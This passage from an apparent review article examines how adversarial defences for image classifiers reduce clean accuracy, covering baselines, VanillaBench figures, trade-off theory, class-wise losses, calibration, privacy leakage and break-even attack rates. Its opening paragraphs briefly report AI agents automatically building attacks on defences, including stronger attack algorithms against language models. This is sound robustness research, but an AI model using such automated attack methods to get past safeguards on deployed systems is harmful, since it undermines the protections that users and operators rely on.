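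These 2025 results are also old, so they are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. The best score on real defences rose from 21% to 37% between the March and July versions, and models have improved greatly since. In March 2026, the project's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

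That month, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had devised stronger attack algorithms than existing ones, mainly by recombining and tuning known methods. The targets were language models, not image classifiers. The paper argues that defences should be tested with at least this kind of automated search.

Adding an agent to an evaluation is inexpensive. The March 2025 attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A successful attack is easy to check, but a failure is useful only if evaluators can confirm from the agent's log that it ran the complete defence and had a working attack, because an agent can also fail by never getting the code to run.

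## Measuring the loss of clean accuracy

The loss of clean accuracy is an undefended baseline's accuracy minus the defended model's accuracy on the same unaltered images. If a paper gives only the defended model's accuracy, say 84%, readers can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten, as Bunzel points out.

Zhang et al. (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, reaching 95.29% clean accuracy without a defence, 85.49% with Madry et al.'s adversarial training and 84.92% with TRADES. TRADES therefore lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, but comparing only the two defended models would show a loss of 0.6 points.

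Some papers call a baseline "vanilla", the usual word for an undefended model, even when the baseline is itself defended. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* adds a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and reports that clean accuracy falls from 85.04% to 84.37%. That is the right comparison for judging the module, but an undefended ResNet-18 reaches about 93.0%, so the whole defence lowers clean accuracy by nearly nine points.

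### Choosing the baseline

Each undefended baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and training data, without the defence | What does the defence itself cost? |
| Best undefended model published by the same year | What did users give up by choosing the defended model when it came out? |
| Best undefended model of any year | What do users give up by choosing it today? |

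The best test of a defence is to compare its clean accuracy with that of an undefended network, but everything else about the training has to match, including pretraining, image augmentation and any synthetic images. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was trained on 300 million synthetic images. If those images would also help an undefended network, a baseline trained without them understates the clean accuracy lost to the defence.

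The cost also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each version at its own budget:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 2.6 points | 69.92% |
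| 4/255 | 86.54% | 5.7 points | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 12.6 points | 41.93% |

Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images reduced the loss of clean accuracy at 8/255 to 7.5 points, but robust accuracy also fell, to 37.56%.

### VanillaBench

In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 models on four RobustBench lists with that of undefended models. Bunzel took the undefended models' best, median and yearly best accuracies from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. For 184 of the defended models, Bunzel also looked up the published accuracy of an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture. The table shows how far the defended models fell short on average, in percentage points.

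| List | Best of any year | Best of same year | Median | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.01 | 11.92 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.71 | 7.70 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.47 | 29.40 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.88 | 17.76 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

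Using the median undefended model as the baseline instead of the best one nearly halves the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet but hardly changes it on CIFAR-10. The same-year column adds little because the best undefended models came out early. The CIFAR-10 model with 99.50% accuracy dates from 2020, and the ImageNet model with 91.00% dates from 2022.

No defended model matched the clean accuracy of the best undefended one. The model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each list was 5.90 points behind on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 3.99 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 20.95 on CIFAR-100 and 12.20 on ImageNet. However, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ lost only 5.85 points on average, about half the average for the whole list. Among published models, high robustness has tended to go with a smaller loss, probably because the most robust models use larger networks and more data.

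The architecture comparison is weak because 94 of the 184 baselines are substitutes. For WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel used the 95.34% clean accuracy of WideResNet-40-8, a much smaller network. The larger network would probably be more accurate without a defence, so the substitute makes the loss look too small. One ℓ2 model appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its undefended baseline.

On CIFAR-100, the stand-in baselines seem to contain an error. The most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, supposedly 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A comparable network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the loss would be about 5.6 points. The average loss of 17.47 points is therefore unreliable. The figure of 13.96 from exact matches is safer, though it comes from only ten models.

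The other baselines have problems too:

- They come from published results, not from retraining under the same conditions. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original training recipes even where better ones exist.
- Papers with Code lists only 20 to 22 undefended models for each CIFAR dataset. Its best CIFAR-10 result up to 2018 is 93.57%, although Bunzel's own architecture baselines include 96.0% from a 2016 paper.
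- Leaving out models trained on extra data doesn't change the best accuracy on any list. On ImageNet the best model is still CoCa, which was pretrained on a huge collection of images and text, so the filter evidently missed it.

Bunzel acknowledges most of these limits and proposes retraining both kinds of model under one protocol. Until someone does that, the losses of 4 to 14 points for exactly matched architectures are the best estimates of how much the defences themselves reduce clean accuracy.

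### Sampling error

A difference of half a point can be chance. If a model labels a share a of n test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( a(1 − a) / n ).

At 94% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.24 percentage points on 10,000 images and 0.75 points on 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so on 1,000 images it runs from roughly 92.5% to 95.5%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports clean and robust accuracy on 1,000 random ImageNet images. For a model with 78% clean accuracy, the standard error on that many images is 1.3 points.

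If the evaluator knows only two models' overall accuracies, the difference between them is more uncertain than either accuracy. Adding the module to ResNet-18 loses 0.67 points, but the standard error calculated from the overall accuracies is about 0.5 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

A paired comparison is more precise. The evaluator runs both models on the same images and counts those that only one model gets right. Suppose the results on 10,000 images are:

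| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model right | 9,250 | 250 |
| Undefended model wrong | 150 | 350 |

The undefended model has 95% accuracy and the defended one 94%. With b = 250 and c = 150 for the images on which they disagree, the loss is (b − c)/n, or 1.0 point, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n,

which is 0.20 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 0.32. Pairing helps because an image that is easy or hard for both models has no effect on the difference. With the same proportions on 1,000 images, the paired standard error would be 0.63 points, too large to establish a one-point loss.

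Published accuracies don't show which images each model got right, so they can't be used for a paired comparison. Evaluators should therefore save every prediction. They should also train each model several times, because sampling error doesn't include differences between training runs. In Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs, TRADES's clean accuracy varied by about 0.3 points at one common setting.

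### A case where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some classification problems, no model can be both highly accurate and robust. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each following a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

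With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that its mean becomes −ηy. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip it. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

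The bound applies to every possible classifier. Let A be its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature matches the label, and B its error rate on those whose first feature doesn't. Its clean error is

e = pA + (1 − p)B.

Now take an attacked input whose first feature matches its label. Its weak features look like those of the other class, so it is statistically identical to a clean input of the other class whose first feature doesn't match. The classifier gets the attacked input right exactly when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens at rate B. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a non-matching first feature right at rate A. Accuracy under this attack is therefore

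pB + (1 − p)A.

Since p is at least 0.5, (1 − p)A is at most p/(1 − p) times pA. And pB is exactly p/(1 − p) times (1 − p)B. Adding these together gives

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · e.

For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, because the bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distributions.

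### The decomposition behind TRADES

An image counts against robust accuracy either because the model already mislabels it or because the model labels it correctly but an allowed change can push it across a decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues write this as

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The TRADES model had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its natural error was 15.08% and its estimated boundary error was 28.31%. The same network without a defence had a natural error of 4.71%, but nearly all its correct answers would be close enough to a boundary for an attack to change them.

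TRADES trains on a loss with one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack. Raising 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
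|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the TRADES setting from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3. An evaluator can therefore make a new defence's loss of clean accuracy look small by comparing the defence with TRADES at a high setting. It is fairer to plot both defences over a range of settings, or to compare clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy.

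The decomposition doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, since both errors could in principle be zero.

### Whether benchmark images force a trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that ordinary image datasets differ from Tsipras and colleagues' example because the distance between their classes is much larger than the perturbation budget. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, in datasets including Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

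| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The training-set distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class with the closest member. A cat image changed by less than r is less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

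The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. In 3,072 dimensions, the images in almost any finite set will be far apart. Random noise images with random labels would pass the same test, yet no classifier could predict the labels of new ones. Building the ideal classifier would also require knowing every possible cat image, not just those in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the full distribution.

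Training results suggest that adversarially trained networks learn the training images but generalise poorly. One such CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on the test images, while an undefended network's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93.81%. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Both rose, so part of the original loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

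The two positions are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a trade-off can be inherent in a problem, but they allow that current training may be missing a classifier that is both accurate and robust on real images. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study two-class problems where the set of possible classifiers is rich enough. They prove that the boundary of a robust classifier then lies within a distance of order ε or √ε of the ideal boundary, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. This result limits a distance, not the share of misclassified images, so it can't be compared with the losses in VanillaBench.

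### More data

If poor generalisation causes much of the loss, more data should reduce it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and a second model trains on them adversarially. The paper proves that this method removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of data matters greatly.

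The history of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fits this explanation. The current leader, which was trained with the synthetic images, is 6.5 points ahead of Madry et al.'s 2018 model in clean accuracy and 29.7 points ahead in robust accuracy. The networks also grew much larger over this period, so the extra data can't explain all of the improvement.

Extra training images don't always improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful signal in hard examples is smaller than the perturbation budget. Adding such examples to adversarial training raised clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowered robust accuracy on them. Hard examples resemble Tsipras and colleagues' weak features, which help only when there is no attack.

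### Mixing a robust model with a standard one

Another approach is to combine two finished models. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the class probabilities of a standard model g and a robust model h:

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x), with α between 0.5 and 1.

The method relies on robust models usually being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues make the standard model put all its probability on one class, so that it has the same influence on every image. Take a picture of a cat and α = 0.6:

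| | Robust model, cat / dog | Standard model | Mixture, cat / dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.40 / 0.45 | Cat | 0.64 / 0.27 |
| Attacked image | 0.85 / 0.10 | Dog | 0.51 / 0.46 |

On the clean image, the robust model is wrong but has low confidence, so the standard model corrects the combined prediction. On the attacked image, the standard model is wrong, but the robust model is confident enough to keep the combined prediction correct. The combined prediction always matches the robust model's if the robust model's top class leads its second by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here. Bai and colleagues also transform the robust model's logits to widen large leads and shrink small ones, which requires tuning only three numbers and no retraining.

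On CIFAR-100, the mixture of a standard and a robust model had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the robust model alone and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. Compared with the robust model, it made 28.5% fewer clean errors on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% more errors under attack. On ImageNet, it made 12.1% fewer clean errors and 2.6% more under attack. Bai and colleagues tested the whole mixture with a version of AutoAttack adapted to it. Testing the whole mixture matters because an attacker can change its output without changing the robust model's label. The attacker only has to reduce the robust model's margin enough for the standard model's wrong prediction to determine the output.

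Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ in Bunzel's survey, this mixture came closest to the best undefended model in clean accuracy, trailing it by 4.27 points. The natural baseline for a mixture is its own standard component, since a user could run that model alone.

### Changes to adversarial training

Recent work also tries to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to a decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255 could fool the model. Using weaker attacks on these images during training raised clean accuracy and barely affected robustness, whereas doing the same for the other images made the model much less robust. This suggests that standard adversarial training gives up some clean accuracy with almost no gain in robustness.

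In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start from a pretrained network and update only about 5% of its weights, the ones with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10 with one vision transformer, their method's clean accuracy was 3.04 points higher than that of LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 2.83 points higher. It was also more accurate than full adversarial training under all four attacks they used. They compared only defended models, so their results show a better trade-off but not how much clean accuracy the defence loses relative to an undefended model.

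*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* traces part of the trade-off to the network's last layer, which usually scores each class with a weighted sum of features. Scoring by distance to each class's average features makes the output less sensitive to small changes, which helps against attacks but makes similar classes harder to tell apart. The paper therefore uses the weighted-sum layer's predictions to adjust the class averages before measuring distances.

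Any claim to have reduced the loss of clean accuracy also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, because the defence may have gained accuracy by becoming less robust, as DUCAT did.

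## Costs that clean accuracy does not show

Clean accuracy is a good first measure of a defence's drawbacks. Measuring it takes one pass through the network per unaltered test image, while AutoAttack can take thousands. It also doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill, whereas a better attack can lower a reported robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy also helps evaluators identify useless defences. A CIFAR-10 classifier that answers "cat" for every image never changes its answer, so no attack can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Its attack success rate is zero if the evaluator counts only images it classified correctly before the attack, but its clean accuracy is only 10%.

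The size of the accuracy loss may determine which model a company chooses. Bunzel compares a two-point loss to an acceptable insurance premium, and notes that a ten-point loss could make the model unusable.

A defence can leave clean accuracy unchanged and still do harm. Suppose an undefended model has 94% accuracy in each of ten classes, and the defended model has 97% in nine classes and 67% in the tenth. Both average 94%, so the measured loss is zero, but accuracy has dropped by 27 points for anyone who relies on the tenth class.

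### Uneven losses across classes

Adversarial training harms some classes more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training and compared the results by class. The table shows the two classes on which the undefended network had the highest error and the two on which it had the lowest. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD at 8/255, where the undefended network scored zero in every class.

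| Class | Clean error, undefended | Clean error, defended | Increase | Robust accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 points | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 points | 33.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 points | 65.7% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 points | 59.2% |

Cats lost eight times as much clean accuracy as ships and gained less than a third as much robustness. The relative increase in errors was more even, at a factor of 3.1 for cats, 2.7 for dogs, 3.4 for cars and 1.8 for ships. But tripling the error rate adds far more errors in a class that starts at 11% than in one that starts at 2%.

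Xu and colleagues argue that the uneven loss is more than a side effect of lower average accuracy, and they prove it for a simple problem with a compact, easy class and a widely spread, hard class. In a one-dimensional version, a measurement averages −2 in the easy class and +2 in the hard class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best cut-off, −0.34, misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

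An attacker who can move x by 1 shifts the averages to −1 and +1. Under this attack, a cut-off of 0.24 gives the fewest errors. On clean data, that cut-off misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 18.9% of the hard one. The average error rises by only 1.6 points, but the hard class's error rises by 6.8 points while the easy class's falls. In the real network, all four classes in the table got worse, so this mechanism can explain only part of the loss.

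Two defences with nearly the same average clean accuracy can differ widely in clean accuracy on their weakest class. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and with TRADES. Standard adversarial training had an average clean accuracy of 82.72% and a worst-class clean accuracy of 55.80%, while TRADES had 82.54% and 66.10%.

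Larger networks and more data also help the weakest class. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images had 88.61% clean accuracy on average and 75.40% in its worst class. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned it with a penalty on concentrated errors, which raised worst-class accuracy to 78.50%. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on clean images and 0.5 points under AutoAttack. These comparisons include no undefended network, so they show that the harm can be reduced but not how much remains.

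The same pattern appears on ImageNet. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on PGD examples. Its average clean error rose from 20.87% to 32.18%, and the standard deviation of error across classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so some of this spread is sampling noise. Removing the expected noise leaves standard deviations of about 14.7 and 16.7 points, so noise does not explain the increase. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared nine qualities across 326 ImageNet models and also found that adversarial training significantly worsened the balance between classes.

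When each class has few test images, accuracy on the worst class is an unreliable statistic. Jin and colleagues report a worst-class clean accuracy of 26% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but the lowest of 200 noisy estimates is low partly by chance. A better method is to pick the weakest tenth of the classes using half the test images, then measure accuracy on those classes using the other half.

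Whether better defences widen the gap between classes depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 CIFAR-10 models by how far the correct class leads the strongest wrong one. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between classes, which is true in absolute terms. But cats scored 0.283, or 61% of the average, in the model with the highest robust accuracy, and 0.039, or 45%, in the model with the lowest. The scores measure confidence margins rather than success against attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of robustness.

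### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. If a model is about 60% confident on 100 images and gets 85 right, the gap for that group is 25 percentage points. Clean accuracy does not measure calibration because it depends only on whether the predicted labels are correct.

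Studies of how adversarial training affects confidence and calibration appear to conflict. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 defended models with undefended versions of the same architectures and found that the defended ones were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, even on clean images. Hesse and colleagues, however, saw a trend towards higher calibration error after adversarial training.

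*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports that adversarially trained models tend to be underconfident, based on 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers. If adversarial training moves a model from overconfidence to underconfidence, its calibration error can fall or rise, depending on how far the model moves.

Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error of 0.67 for undefended CIFAR-10 models and 0.19 for defended ones. An overconfident model with 95% accuracy can have an expected calibration error of at most 0.05, because its confidence can't exceed 100%. The 0.67 must therefore be a different measure, such as the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions. Their result on overconfidence doesn't depend on this figure.

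Underconfidence on clean images is easy to correct by dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen on separate clean images. This changes the confidence without changing any predicted label. The same constant may not suit attacked or corrupted images, so the evaluator should check those too. Grabinski and colleagues found that the confidence of defended models helped to identify their errors, but under attacks unlike those used in training, it worked about as poorly as the confidence of undefended models.

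Poor confidence estimates also limit how often a system can answer. Sournac and colleagues measured the share of attacked images that three defended CIFAR-10 models could accept at a 5% risk of error. The shares were only 26%, 23% and 18%, and the model with the highest robust accuracy had the 23% share.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Cameras produce blur, noise and compression errors without any attacker. Amerehi and Healy tested their networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 41.94% to 28.59%, a loss of 13.4 points, compared with 11.3 points on clean images.

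Adding labels for image transformations during training reduced both losses, to 5.8 points on clean images and 8.4 on corrupted ones. The model's reported robust accuracy of 67.3% is harder to believe than these figures, which don't depend on the attack. The budget was 0.03, nearly twice the usual 4/255, yet the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey has only 62.12% at 4/255. The network also has extra outputs for the transformations, which may have misdirected the attack as DUCAT's dummy classes did.

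Clean accuracy is a better guide to accuracy on corrupted images when defences share the same training setup. Sournac and colleagues trained seven defended CIFAR-10 models with the same basic augmentation, and all seven were between 8 and 9.5 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones. But when they trained one of the methods, IKL-AT, with a richer set of image alterations, its clean accuracy barely changed (85.04% to 85.28%) while its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 76.69% to 78.16%.

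Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness to sketches, silhouettes and artistic versions of objects, but they define robustness as accuracy on those images divided by clean accuracy. Suppose an undefended model labels 80% of clean images and 32% of sketches correctly, and a defended model labels 70% and 30% correctly. The defended model has the higher ratio, 0.43 instead of 0.40, but it labels fewer sketches correctly. Evaluators should report both accuracies as well as the ratio.

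A model such as CLIP needs a broader test because people use it to recognise categories it was not specifically trained on. Adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset can damage that ability without lowering accuracy on the same dataset. Lu and colleagues therefore tested their fine-tuned CLIP on 16 datasets with one label per image and one dataset with several labels per image.

### Attacks outside the threat model

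A defence may give little protection against changes that its developers did not train for. For example, the ℓ∞-trained network kept only 10.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, and DiffPure failed almost completely under smooth changes. This limits the benefit of a defence, but it is a cost only if the undefended model does better under the same attack, so the evaluator needs to test both. A defence can still have an indirect cost if users trust the defended model where it is no safer.

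### Changes that should alter the label

Robust training makes a model's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, including some that should change the prediction. If a handwritten 8 lies within ε of a handwritten 3, a classifier that is robust on the 3 must mislabel the 8, because it has to label everything within ε of the 3 as a 3.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to MNIST images that altered the digit people saw, but adversarially trained and certified models still gave the original label. Defending against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse at detecting these changes. Clean accuracy does not reveal this problem because it is measured on unaltered images.

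The problem should be smaller on CIFAR-10, where images of different classes are normally much further apart than the budget of 8/255, but it still exists. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original labels. A model that scored well above 90% at this budget would probably be ignoring changes that people can see.

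An evaluator can test for this by showing people the altered images without the originals. The evaluator then counts the images that most people assign to a new class but the model still assigns to the old one. The same count for the undefended model is the baseline.

### Leakage of training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses whether a particular image was in the training set. This matters when the images are private, such as medical scans. The attack works because models behave differently on images they were trained on.

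The simplest membership inference attack guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly. On an equal mix of training and test images, it beats random guessing by half the gap between the model's training and test accuracy. It would be right 58.2% of the time for Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 53.1% for their undefended one.

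Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that defences can make it easier for an attacker to tell whether an image was in the training set. The attacker's advantage over random guessing increased by up to 4.5 times. The large synthetic datasets behind today's leading models may since have narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, which this attack exploits. Anyone training on private images should measure the leak on the finished model.

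### Training compute

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD needs about eleven forward and backward passes per update instead of one, with ten to find the adversarial examples and one to update the weights. The best defended models also use larger networks and more data than an undefended model would need for similar clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy barely reflects the extra model size used to gain robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists two versions of one defended ImageNet model, with 26.3 million and 103.8 million parameters. The larger version's accuracy is only 1.3 points higher on clean images but 6.5 points higher under AutoAttack.

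Some of the training computation is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how robust accuracy depends on model size and the amount and quality of data. They found that earlier record holders had used more computation than they needed, and beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. They also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, so more computation alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap.

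### Benefits that clean accuracy also misses

Robust training can improve a model in ways that its clean accuracy doesn't reflect. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used defended and undefended ImageNet networks as starting points for other image tasks. The defended networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often did better on the new tasks. For a company that only wants a starting point, the drop in ImageNet accuracy therefore overstates the harm of robust training, which may even help.

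Hesse and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes models rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People also tend to rely on shape, but the change isn't always an advantage, since some applications depend on texture.

### The break-even share of attacks

Whether a defence is worth its loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, L the loss of clean accuracy and G the gain in robust accuracy. The defence adds errors on (1 − q)L of all inputs and prevents them on qG. The two are equal when

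q = L / (L + G).

In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with a typical 96.0% for undefended models, and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, compared with roughly zero. So L is 2.4 points, G is 75.3 points, and the break-even share is 2.4/77.7, or about 3%. The defended model makes fewer errors if attackers have altered more than that share of the inputs.

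The break-even share is sensitive to the baseline. The 96.0% is the median for matched architectures on that leaderboard, not this network's accuracy without its defence. If this network could reach 98% undefended, the share would rise from 3.1% to 5.5%. A later attack lowered the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, which raises the share only to 3.2%.

The break-even point is much higher on other datasets. It is 15% for ImageNet, based on Bunzel's averages of an 8.52-point loss and 46.69% robust accuracy. For CIFAR-100 it is about 30%, although that figure combines the average loss for ten models with the average robustness of 38 models.

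The break-even share also differs between classes. For Xu and colleagues' network, it is 5% for ships, 6% for cars, 33% for dogs and 58% for cats. If attackers altered less than 58% of cat images, the defence would cause more errors on cats than it prevented. These figures are minimums, because a stronger attack than PGD would reduce the defence's gain.

So far, every error has counted equally. If an error caused by an attacker does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, and running the defence costs as much per image as c ordinary errors, the formula becomes

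q = (L + c) / (L + kG).

For the CIFAR-10 model with no running cost, the break-even share falls to 0.3% if attacks do ten times as much harm, and rises to 24% if they do a tenth as much. The formula also shows that a defence can have a cost even when clean accuracy is unchanged. A defence with L = 0, the same gain of 75.3 points, and a running cost equal to one ordinary error per 100 images breaks even only when attackers have altered 1.3% of the inputs.

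Assuming a fixed share of attacks is doubtful, because attackers respond to the defence. An attacker with a copy of the model can test altered images in private and submit only those that work. The leading CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of attacked images, so the attacker needs about four candidates for each success. Every altered image that reaches the system then succeeds, G is zero, and the defence never breaks even on this measure. It may still help by making each success take more work, or by protecting particular images that the attacker can't replace.

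Attackers may also give up. If the defence deterred all of them, the defended model would make 6.4 errors per 100 inputs and the undefended one would make 4 + 96q, where q is the share of inputs that would be attacks without the defence. The two models would break even at q = 2.5%. Someone who looked only at current traffic would see no attacks and might wrongly conclude that the defence was unnecessary. It is safer to estimate the share of inputs that are attacks separately with and without the defence, and report a range.

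### A cost table

The table below lists what to measure for an adversarially trained network, a purifier and a detector, with earlier results where they exist. An evaluator should take the same measurements on the undefended model, and mark unmeasured costs as unknown rather than zero.

| Cost | Adversarially trained network | Purifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Loss of clean accuracy: about 2.4 points for the most robust CIFAR-10 model | DiffPure: 90.98% clean accuracy on average, but only 76.56% of images right in all ten attempts | Share of clean images rejected, such as 1% |
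| Weakest classes | 23.5 points for cats in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Loss per class over repeated purifications | Share of clean images rejected in each class |
| Calibration | Error before and after rescaling the logits | Error of the averaged prediction | Error on accepted images |
| Corrupted images | 13.4 points for an ImageNet ResNet-50 | Accuracy for each type of corruption | Share of corrupted images rejected |
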